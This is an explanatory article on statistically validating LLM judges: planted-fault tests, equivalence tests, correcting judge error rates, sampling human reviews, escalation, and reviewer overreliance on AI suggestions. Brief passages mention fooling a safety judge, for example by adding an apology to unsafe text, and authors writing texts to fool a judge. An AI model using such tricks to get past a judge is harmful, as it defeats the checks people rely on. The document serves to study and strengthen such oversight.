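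The faults should also differ. If someone makes 300 bad texts by deleting the same warning from 300 versions of one leaflet, the judge will probably catch or miss nearly all of them. The 3/*n* rule assumes independent tries, but this test is closer to a single try.

A test set for people should have few bad texts, because readers miss more when faults are rare. An LLM judge that receives each text in a fresh prompt can't tell how common faults are in the other texts, so half of its test set can be bad without changing how it behaves. This isn't true of a judge that reads texts in batches. In either case, the share of accepted texts that are bad must be calculated using the real base rate of bad texts, not the test set's.

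Testing the human reviewers whom the judge would replace on some of the same planted faults gives a baseline for the judge. The experts in *EduPanel* caught only 44% of the planted errors. A judge that missed 5% would fail a 1% limit but still catch far more errors than those experts did.

Finally, whoever writes the judge's prompt should adjust it on one set of texts and test the final version once on another. Suppose someone instead tries 20 prompts on the same 50 bad texts and keeps the best, and each prompt has a true miss rate of 5%. A given prompt has an 8% chance of catching all 50. If the prompts' misses were independent, there would be an 80% chance that at least one prompt caught them all. Real prompts share many of their misses, so the chance is lower, but the best prompt's score still overstates how many bad texts it catches.

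### Testing for equivalence

The alternative annotator test checks only whether the judge is not much worse than a person. An equivalence test checks whether the group's agreement stays practically the same, neither lower nor higher, when the judge replaces a person. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of the equivalence test a statistical Turing test.

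One way to test an LLM judge is to measure a group's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, then replace each person in turn with the model and measure it again. This is repeated on hundreds of random resamples of the texts. The last step is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". One test checks that agreement hasn't fallen by more than a margin, the other that it hasn't risen by more than that margin, and the model has to pass both. The margin is a chosen fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate human groups who labelled the same texts.

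He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on the truthfulness of politicians' statements. It passed on the films (*p* = 0.004) but failed on the statements (*p* = 0.155). They conclude that a model can replace people more easily on matters of preference than on matters that need knowledge.

| | Film ratings | Politicians' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
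| Alpha, one person replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |

The numbers for the statements don't support much of a conclusion. People hardly agreed with one another, so even random labels changed alpha by only 0.008, well within the margin. Random labels failed the test too, but with a *p* of 0.092 they came closer to passing than GPT-4o mini did. The t-test also treats every resample as a new observation, so drawing more resamples can lower the p-value without any new data.

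The upper limit of an equivalence test is often unhelpful when deciding whether to use a judge. A judge that tracks people's shared opinion more reliably than a typical person does will raise the group's agreement, and the test can fail it for that. The upper limit makes sense when the disagreement itself matters, as in a study of how differently people react to a joke.

Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the alternative annotator test, keep the measure of agreement but drop the upper limit. Their test draws three people's labels for each text and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If people have an alpha of 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4, so the judge may lower alpha by at most 0.04. Different people can label different texts, so the test suits crowdsourced work where nobody labels everything.

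In simulations with 200 texts, the test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 texts, it accepted 88% of the more accurate judges. One real dataset of images had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

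This test also catches a judge that approves everything. Suppose 2 texts in 100 are bad and three annotators label every text correctly. Replacing one annotator with that judge lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.5. The judge fails because the annotators never disagree with each other, which makes the allowance zero.

However, a judge that answers at random can pass the test when people barely agree with each other. In the simulations, this began to happen when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Neither dataset in the equivalence study meets that threshold, though the film ratings come very close.

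An LLM judge can also pass the test against all the annotators together but fail it against some groups of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group. The other three failed for the Latinx annotators.

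### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing what the judges measure. In the terms they borrow from the social sciences, a measurement is *reliable* if it gives the same result when repeated, and *valid* if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid. Tiwari's small LLaMA judge was also reliable but not valid, because its scores were consistent but wrong.

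Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the usual evidence for a judge's validity, correlation with human scores, shows only *convergent validity*, meaning agreement with another measurement. They add that the human scores may not be valid themselves. Their example is SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that many researchers use to test judges. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries side by side, and their instructions defined fluency as well-written, grammatical sentences. Three later papers gave their LLM judges different tasks. One didn't define fluency, and another used its own definition. The scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and the judges saw the summaries one at a time or in pairs. Even if a judge's scores correlate with the annotators', it isn't clear what quality both are measuring.

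The objection applies to the alternative annotator test and to both tests based on alpha, since all three compare the judge only with people. Omar and colleagues say themselves that their test can't detect errors that the model and the annotators share. It applies much less to planted faults, where the tester knows the answer without asking anyone. For matters of judgement there is no such answer, but an organisation can still test whether the judge responds to the right things:

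- Change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict stays the same. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge classify it as harmless.
- Change something that should matter and see whether the verdict changes. A judge of helpfulness should give a lower score to a chatbot's answer after someone deletes the deadline.
- Compare the verdicts with what happens later. If citizens who received highly rated answers miss their deadlines as often as those who received poorly rated ones, the ratings don't measure helpfulness.

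The last check takes the longest and is the only one that doesn't depend on anybody's idea of what a good answer looks like.

### The evidence a judge needs before it works alone

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a checklist of 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. Among other things, they ask whether the test included hard cases, which prompts the users tried and when they stopped adjusting, and how they will maintain or retire the judge. The checklist sets no pass marks, because those depend on how much harm a missed text does. Before a judge accepts texts that no person will read, an organisation should have:

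- a written standard for what makes a text bad, and a limit on the miss rate that follows from the harm it will tolerate;
- reference labels from people who worked without seeing the judge's verdicts, with a record of who they were, how often they disagreed and how the organisation settled each dispute;
- the number of misses among known bad texts for each kind of fault that matters, with the upper limit that this number supports (no misses among 50 bad texts means "below 6%", not "zero");
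- the false-alarm rate on a random sample of ordinary texts, reported separately from the results on hard cases;
- for matters of judgement, a comparison with at least three people on about 100 texts, separately for each question, with the allowance fixed beforehand and enough human agreement to make a pass meaningful;
- results on texts that someone wrote to fool the judge, if authors gain anything from its approval;
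- a final test on texts that played no part in choosing the model or the prompt;
- a record of the exact model version, prompt and settings, and a rule for texts on which the judge returns no usable verdict;
- a plan for retesting whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of text changes.

A small change in how a judge is set up or used can undo a good test result. In the tests by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 29% of the datasets when it reasoned step by step and on 53% when it took a majority over several prompts. GPT-5.4's miss rate in the gaze review also changed with the screening procedure. After a change of model or prompt, the organisation can rerun the judge on the bad texts it already has, provided nobody has used them to adjust the new prompt. This takes little work. To test the judge on a new kind of text, the organisation needs new bad texts, because the old ones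 may not contain the mistakes that writers make in that kind of text.

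## How many human reviews a large collection needs

Finding out what share of 10,000 chatbot answers is bad, but not which ones, takes far fewer human reviews than reading them all. If people read *n* randomly chosen texts and find that a share θ is bad, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*). With 200 reviews and 10% bad texts, the margin is 4.2 percentage points, whether the collection holds ten thousand or ten million texts. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

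An LLM judge can read the whole collection, but its misses and false alarms distort the count of bad texts. People have to review enough texts to correct the count, and the judge is worth using only if that takes fewer reviews than estimating the count without the judge.

### Correcting the judge's count

The usual correction uses a judge's *sensitivity*, the share of bad texts it flags (one minus the miss rate), and its *specificity*, the share of good texts it passes (one minus the false-alarm rate). The flagged texts are the bad ones it catches plus the good ones it wrongly rejects:

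- flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

- true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of 10,000 texts. The true share of bad texts is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. At that share, the 667 bad texts would produce 533 correct flags and the 9,333 good ones would produce 467 false alarms, which add up to the 1,000 texts flagged.

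The raw count can also be right or too low. If 20% of the texts were bad, this judge would flag 20%, because its misses and false alarms would cancel out. If half were bad, it would flag only 42.5%.

### When the correction makes things worse

The example treats the judge's two rates as known, but somebody has to estimate them from texts that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this adds to the uncertainty. Write *F* for the flagged share, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, *N* for the number of texts the judge reads, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of bad and good texts used to test it. The variance of the corrected share θ is then about

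- [ *F*(1 − *F*)/*N* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator come from random variation in the flagged share, the measured specificity and the measured sensitivity. Dividing by the denominator magnifies all three, especially when the judge is barely better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

If people test the judge on 100 good and 100 bad texts, the margin of error is 5.4 percentage points, so the true share of bad texts could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity. Because most of the texts are good, an error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the estimated share by more than a point. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest running a small pilot and then dividing the labels unevenly between good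 and bad texts. Testing on 177 good texts and 23 bad ones reduces the margin to 4.3 points.

But if people had read 200 random texts from the collection without a judge, the margin would have been 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human review alone, assuming people label random texts and the judge reads an unlimited number. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above 85% when half the texts are bad. By the same formula, both must be about 95% when 6.7% are bad. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tried was accurate enough for the correction to beat human review alone.

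One advantage of the correction is that the labelled texts can come from elsewhere. An organisation that has already tested its judge on planted faults can reuse those results, even though the test set contained far more bad texts than the new collection. This works as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

### Error rates borrowed from another collection

An LLM judge's error rates often differ between the systems it assesses. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three LLM judges assess code written by 35 configurations of an AI coding agent, using software tests as the reference labels. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of the code that failed the tests from one configuration and 69% from another. The judges tended to accept failed code more often when it came from stronger configurations.

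Li then corrected the verdicts on each new version of the agent with the judge's error rates on the previous version. This raised the average error in the estimated difference between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was only about 0.2 to 0.4 for these judges, so modest mismatches in error rates between versions produced large errors in the estimates.

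The correction can reverse which of two models appears more accurate. In one test in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct the verdicts on both models, Gemma appeared 22 points less accurate than Qwen with one judge and 33 points less accurate with another.

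More human labels may not help if they don't come from the work being evaluated. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated four AI agents and a judge whose average error rates were known exactly. Success rates corrected with those averages were still off by up to 24.5 points, because the agents' work differed in ways that affected the judge. When people instead reviewed a random sample of each agent's own work, the average error stayed below 0.3 points.

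### Judging everything and reviewing a random part

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns this kind of random review into a two-stage study design. First, the LLM judge rates every text. Then people rate a random sample, with the organisation setting each text's chance of selection. The aim is to estimate the average rating people would have given if they had read everything, and the judge's ratings only help with that estimate.

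The calculation goes like this:

1. Use the judge's rating to predict the human verdict on every text.
2. Average the predictions over the whole collection.
3. For each text that people reviewed, subtract the prediction from the human verdict. Divide the difference by the text's chance of selection, so that it also stands for similar texts that nobody reviewed.
4. Add up these differences, divide by the size of the collection and add the result to the average prediction.

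As a formula, with *Y*ᵢ for the human verdict on text *i* (1 if bad, 0 if good, or a score), *p*ᵢ for the prediction, πᵢ for the chance of selection, and δᵢ = 1 if people reviewed the text and 0 if they didn't:

- estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ [ *p*ᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ)(*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ]

Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 texts and people review a random 500. By chance, 60 of those 500 are flagged, slightly more than the expected 50. The reviewers find that 38 of the 500, or 7.6%, are bad. The table shows the estimate for three ways of turning the judge's verdicts into predictions.

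| Predicted chance that a text is bad | Average prediction | Correction from the 500 reviews | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% if flagged, 1% if not | 6.9% | −0.5 points | 6.4% |
| 90% if flagged, 10% if not | 18.0% | −12.0 points | 6.0% |
| 50% for every text | 50.0% | −42.4 points | 7.6% |

The predictions in the second row are far too pessimistic, but the human reviews remove the error. In the last row, the predictions don't use the judge's output, so the estimate is just the share that the human reviewers found in their sample.

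This works because δᵢ/πᵢ equals 1 on average, so over many random samples the second part of the formula cancels whatever the predictions add in the first. Statisticians call such an estimator *doubly robust*, because it is right for large samples if either the predictions or the chances of selection are right. Here the organisation knows the chances of selection, so a poor judge can't bias the result.

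The guarantee holds only if the texts for human review are chosen at random. It fails if reviewers skip long texts or pick the interesting ones. Ameur and colleagues add that the prediction for a text should not use that text's own human verdict.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. When people labelled 80 tasks in Li's study, the interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide without a judge. Taking the judge's verdicts at face value as predictions widened it to 19.8 points, while giving them only as much weight as the human labels justified narrowed it to 14.2 points.

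When the human labels are drawn from the same collection, this approach gives narrower intervals than the sensitivity–specificity correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two on Chatbot Arena votes, with about 45 human labels for each pair of chatbots. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide when the judge's verdicts were suitably weighted. With the correction they were 76 to 96 points wide, and the widest excluded almost no value between 0% and 100%.

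### From 200 human reviews to 65

Kim's sample-size calculation starts from *n*\*, the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. It also needs *R*², the squared correlation between the predictions and the human verdicts, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. If every text has the same chance π of selection and human verdicts have variance σ², the variance of the estimate is about

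- (σ²/*N*) × [ 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − *R*²) ]

The 1 in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people read all *N* texts. The rest is the price of having them read only some. Setting this variance equal to σ²/*n*\* and writing π as *n*/*N* gives the number of human reviews:

- *n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

In Kim's example, the organisation wants the precision of 200 human reviews and *R*² is 0.7. If the judge reads 2,000 texts, *n* = 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7) = 64.5, so people need to review 65.

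| Texts the judge reads | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 |
| 2,000 | 65 |
| 20,000 | 61 |
| Unlimited | 60 |

The number of human reviews needed never falls below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), here 200 × 0.3 = 60, however many texts the judge reads. Those reviews measure how far off the judge's predictions are, and having the judge read more texts doesn't improve that measurement.

The organisation has to guess *R*² from a pilot study or earlier work. If it plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews give only as much precision as about 126 reviews used alone. The estimate remains valid, but its margin of error is wider than planned. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of *R*².

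An *R*² of 0.7 is also hard to reach when bad texts are rare. For a judge that only flags or passes texts, *R*² is (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² × θ(1 − θ) / (*F*(1 − *F*)). The table gives *R*² for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Share of bad texts | Share flagged | *R*² | Fewest reviews for the precision of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 0.18 | 164 |
| 6.7% | 10% | 0.39 | 123 |
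| 20% | 20% | 0.56 | 88 |
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.58 | 85 |

Measured *R*² values are often low too. In Li's study, the median correlation between judges and reference labels was 0.62 for agents that use websites and 0.31 for the coding agent. Squaring these gives *R*² values of about 0.38 and 0.10.

Kim points out that even a modest *R*² saves some human reviews, but Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge only if *R*² is at least 0.2 and preferably 0.4. Arawjo's advice seems more practical, because at an *R*² of 0.1 a judge saves at most 20 reviews out of 200, and the pilot study alone could require that many. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels however good the judge is, because the method can perform badly with very few.

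As when testing a judge, the organisation should fix the number of reviews in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 texts. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the runs. They also describe intervals that stay valid when recalculated after every text, but these are wider.

### Reviewing more of the texts that the judge predicts badly

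A judge may predict human verdicts well for some kinds of text and badly for others. In Kim's example, *R*² is 0.8 in one group of 500 texts and 0.3 in another group of 500. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. The total is smallest when each text's chance of selection is proportional to √(1 − *R*²) for its group.

Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take 102 reviews, compared with 94 for the best split. The largest reduction Kim reports is 12.9%, when *R*² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. A bad split can add far more reviews than the best split removes. Reviewing 150 texts from the well-predicted group and 45 from the other takes 195 reviews to reach the same precision. An organisation that doesn't know which groups its judge predicts poorly should therefore review every group at the same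 rate.

Kim's calculation assumes that human verdicts vary equally among flagged and unflagged texts. When bad texts are rare, they don't, and the gain can be larger. In the example with 10,000 texts and 6.7% bad, about half of the flagged texts are bad but only 1.5% of the others are, so most of the uncertainty is about the flagged ones. Reviewing both groups at the same rate takes 124 reviews to match the precision of 200 reviews chosen at random without using the flags. Reviewing 26 of the 1,000 flagged texts and 56 of the 9,000 others achieves the same precision with 82.

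Such a small sample is risky, though. There is a 43% chance that none of the 56 unflagged texts is bad, in which case the reviews would not show what the judge misses. Reviewing only flagged texts would be even worse, because it can never reveal a bad text that the judge missed. Reviewing a few hundred unflagged texts would be safer.

### Why a judge often saves less than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) are more pessimistic than Kim. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, they find that a judge helping to grade a new AI model can save at most half of the human labels if it is no better than the model it grades.

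Their result rests on these assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and so is the judge's verdict on it.
- People label a random sample in which every answer has the same chance of selection.
- The method of estimation is unbiased and uses nothing about an answer except the human label and the judge's verdict.
- The judge's verdicts match the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly.

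The first three assumptions imply that no method can reduce the number of human labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *R*²). This is the same limit as Kim's, since going from 200 reviews to 60 is a factor of 1/0.3. The fourth assumption implies that *R*² is at most 0.5, which limits the factor to 2.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. *R*² is then 0.44, and matching 200 human reviews takes at least 112. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, *R*² falls to 0.20 and the number rises to 161.

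Kim's results are therefore compatible with those of Dorner and colleagues. Kim takes *R*² as given and needs no assumption about how good the judge is, while Dorner and colleagues work out which values of *R*² are possible. They also show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of human reviews by at most a factor of 2/ε. An *R*² of 0.7 corresponds to a factor of 3.3, so Kim's example needs a judge that makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the model. This is plausible when checking is easier than writing, as when the judge can compare a claim with a transcript, but much less so when the judge grades a model that is better than itself.

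Dorner and colleagues tested LLM judges on a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot replies. The judges reduced the number of labels needed by less than half in every case except one, when they graded exam answers from Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than the judges. The judges dated from 2023 and 2024, but better judges don't remove the limit if the models they grade also improve.

The limit applies whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad texts, even if people wrote the texts. In a collection of 1,000 texts with 20 bad ones, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 makes 53 mistakes, which is why it saves so little in the table above. The fewer bad texts a collection has, the more accurate a judge must be to save human reviews.

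Dorner and colleagues mention uneven sampling as a possible way around the limit. The example with 82 reviews uses it, since flagged texts are more likely to be selected than the others. A judge that gives a probability can also save somewhat more human reviews than one that answers only yes or no.

### When the human reviewers are wrong

Both Kim and Dorner's team treat the human verdicts as correct. If the reviewers miss a fifth of the bad texts and raise no false alarms, a true share of 6.7% bad texts will be measured as 5.3%. Reviewing more texts will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. False alarms can distort the estimate more. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Reviewers with those rates would report that 12.3% of the same collection was bad, nearly twice the true share.

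Having someone check each objection removes most of the false alarms. To correct for missed faults, the organisation can plant known faults among the texts that people review, then divide the share of texts confirmed as bad by the share of planted faults the reviewers catch. If 4% of the texts are confirmed as bad and reviewers catch 60% of the planted faults, an estimated 6.7% of the texts are bad, provided the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

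## Sharing decisions between an LLM judge and people

Even with an estimate that 6.7% of a collection is bad, a person or an LLM still has to judge every text to decide which ones to reject. When an LLM judge and people share this work, the number of bad texts that get through depends heavily on who can overrule whom.

### Confirming flags or adding objections

Suppose 10,000 texts arrive and 100 of them are bad. The judge misses 10% of the bad texts and flags 5% of the good ones. A person misses 20% of the bad texts and rejects 5% of the good ones. Assume the two make mistakes independently.

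People do the least work when they check only the texts that the judge flags. The judge flags 90 bad texts and 495 good ones, so people read 585. They reject 72 of the bad texts and accept the other 18. They never see the 10 bad texts that the judge accepted, so 28 get through in all, nearly three times as many as if the judge had worked alone.

In the opposite arrangement, people read everything, and either the judge or a person can reject a text. A bad text then gets through only if both miss it, which happens to 2 of the 100.

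| Arrangement | Readings by people | Bad texts accepted, of 100 | Good texts rejected, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | 10 | 495 |
| Person alone | 10,000 | 20 | 495 |
| Person confirms the judge's flags | 585 | 28 | 25 |
| Two people must agree to release a flagged text | 1,073 | 14 | 48 |
| Either can reject | 10,000 | 2 | 965 |

Confirming flags is a *serial* arrangement, because a text has to fail twice in a row before anyone rejects it. Letting either reviewer reject is a *parallel* one. With miss rates *m*₁ for the judge and *m*₂ for the person, and false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂:

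- serial: miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂, false-alarm rate = *f*₁*f*₂
- parallel: miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂, false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

Organisations often have a person check the texts an LLM judge flags, as a safeguard against the judge's mistakes. The person can cancel a flag but can't object to a text the judge accepted, so the check protects only writers whose good texts were wrongly flagged. It can also let a bad text through if the person cancels a correct flag.

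A person released most of the 28 bad texts that get through, so the improvement that takes the least work is to make releasing harder. If a second person has to read the 488 texts that the first would release, only about 4 of the 90 correctly flagged texts would be released. People probably also miss fewer than 20% of bad texts when the judge points to a specific fault, because they then only have to look at one line.

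The parallel arrangement takes a lot of reading. If the judge's rejections are final, people can skip the texts it flags, but they still read the 9,415 it accepts to catch 8 more bad ones, or about 1,200 readings for each. Only about one in 940 of the accepted texts is bad, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are that rare.

Shared mistakes narrow the gap between the two arrangements. With an error correlation of 0.4, about 7 bad texts get through the parallel arrangement instead of 2, and about 23 get through the serial one instead of 28.

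### Escalating when the judge is unsure

If an organisation can have people do more than 585 readings but far fewer than 10,000, it can send them the texts where the judge's confidence is lowest. This is called *escalation*, and it works only if the judge is wrong more often when its confidence is lower.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version with a statistical guarantee for judges that pick the better of two texts. They first tried two simple measures of confidence: the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and a number it writes when asked how sure it is. Both were far too high. On one set of chatbot replies, GPT-4 agreed with people on 72% of pairs, and each measure was off by about 22 percentage points on average.

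Their own measure, *simulated annotators*, works like this:

1. Show the model up to five comparisons that one human annotator has already labelled, followed by the new pair.
2. Repeat this with examples from other annotators, up to five in all.
3. Average the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. The larger average is the confidence.

If the five prompts give the first answer probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 60%, the judge picks that answer with a confidence of 80%, their average. This method reduced the average error in GPT-4's confidence from 22 points to about 10. Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people, because examples with random labels also reduced the error, to 11 points.

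Jung and colleagues then use about 500 pairs with known human verdicts to decide how much confidence is enough. They choose a tolerable rate of disagreement between the judge and people, α, and a tolerable risk, δ, that the true rate exceeds α. They begin with a confidence threshold close to 100% and lower it gradually. At each threshold, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs where its confidence is above the threshold, and calculate an upper limit on the true rate. They stop when the limit exceeds α and keep the last threshold that passed.

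For example, let α and δ both be 10%. At one threshold, 200 pairs qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 13 of them, or 6.5%. The upper limit is about 9.3%, so this threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 250 pairs qualify and the judge disagrees with people on 20, or 8%. The upper limit is nearly 11%, so the organisation keeps the higher threshold.

The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the judge agrees with the human majority on at least a share 1 − α of the pairs it decides. Jung and colleagues tested it with three models in sequence, passing a pair to a stronger and more expensive model whenever the weaker one's confidence was too low. On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the models decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. On chatbot replies, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time, the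 models decided 63.2% of the pairs at a target of 85%.

Jung and colleagues leave the remaining pairs undecided, so an organisation that needs a verdict on every pair has to have people judge the rest. For 10,000 pairs of summaries, people would judge about 4,400, in addition to the 500 labelled pairs used to set the threshold. One person per pair may not be enough, because people also tend to disagree more about the pairs the judge leaves undecided. Among the chatbot replies, an average of 81.5% of people gave the majority's verdict on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others.

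The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **The labelled texts must be a random sample of the kind of text the judge will assess.** Jung and colleagues also tried replies from chatbots that were absent from the labelled sample, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of trials. That is a mild change compared with an author who is trying to fool the judge.
- **The human majority is the standard.** Where most people are wrong, a judge that repeats their mistake counts as right.
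- **The limit applies to the average over all decided texts.** When bad texts are rare, a judge that confidently accepts everything can meet a 90% target while missing every one of them.

An organisation looking for rare faults should therefore set the threshold using only texts known to be bad, so that the judge confidently accepts no more than a chosen share of them. This takes as many bad texts as any other test of a low miss rate.

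### Confident mistakes and random audits

If a text misleads the model under all five prompts, the model's confidence is high, so neither the stronger model nor a person checks the text. Escalating only when a panel disagrees has the same weakness. People who read only the items that divided Kohli's nine judges would have missed the 29 on which all nine gave the same wrong answer.

The guarantee allows a certain share of such mistakes but doesn't show where they are. To find out how common they are, people have to read a random sample of the texts the judge accepted, including those it accepted most confidently.

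Such an audit won't catch many bad texts. In the example, the judge accepts 9,415 texts, of which 10 are bad. If a person who misses 20% of bad texts reads 300 of the accepted texts, chosen at random, the chance of finding a bad one is less than one in four. But if the authors' habits change and the judge begins to miss half of the 100 bad texts instead of a tenth, that chance rises to 72%. A weekly audit would probably reveal the change within two weeks. Measuring the miss rate precisely takes a larger sample, as it does for any small share.

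### What people do after seeing a verdict

These calculations assume that the person's verdict doesn't depend on the judge's, but it often does if the person sees the judge's verdict first.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran the crowdworker experiment that Tallam described, and reported it in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They registered the design in advance and recruited 410 people. In the main part, crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some crowdworkers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

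| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

People adopted the suggested labels even though they were told the suggestions came from AI. There was no sign that the suggestions saved time. People took longer with them, though this may be because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

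Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the people's labels with the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions in plain text. The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about the conversations. People without suggestions found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people with suggestions found 19.

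There was no answer key, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. But five people who all saw the same suggestion don't give five independent opinions, so their agreement is poor evidence that it was right.

Specialists follow wrong suggestions too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

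People might resist a wrong answer better if they have time to investigate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research, which half of them did with suggestions from GPT-4.

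Participants with the suggestions reached the right answer 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but even when GPT-4 was wrong, they were more confident in its answer after the research than before it. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it.

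Everyone in this experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show whether researching first would have helped. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues varied the order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Their participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own verdict. Incorrect support harmed their judgments more when they received it first.

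The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* calls uncritical approval of a machine's verdict *rubber-stamping*, and points out that it can spread. Many evaluation tools have a person correct the judge's scores, then give the corrections back to the judge as examples. If the person merely agreed, the examples are the judge's own scores presented as human judgments.

### Decide first, then compare

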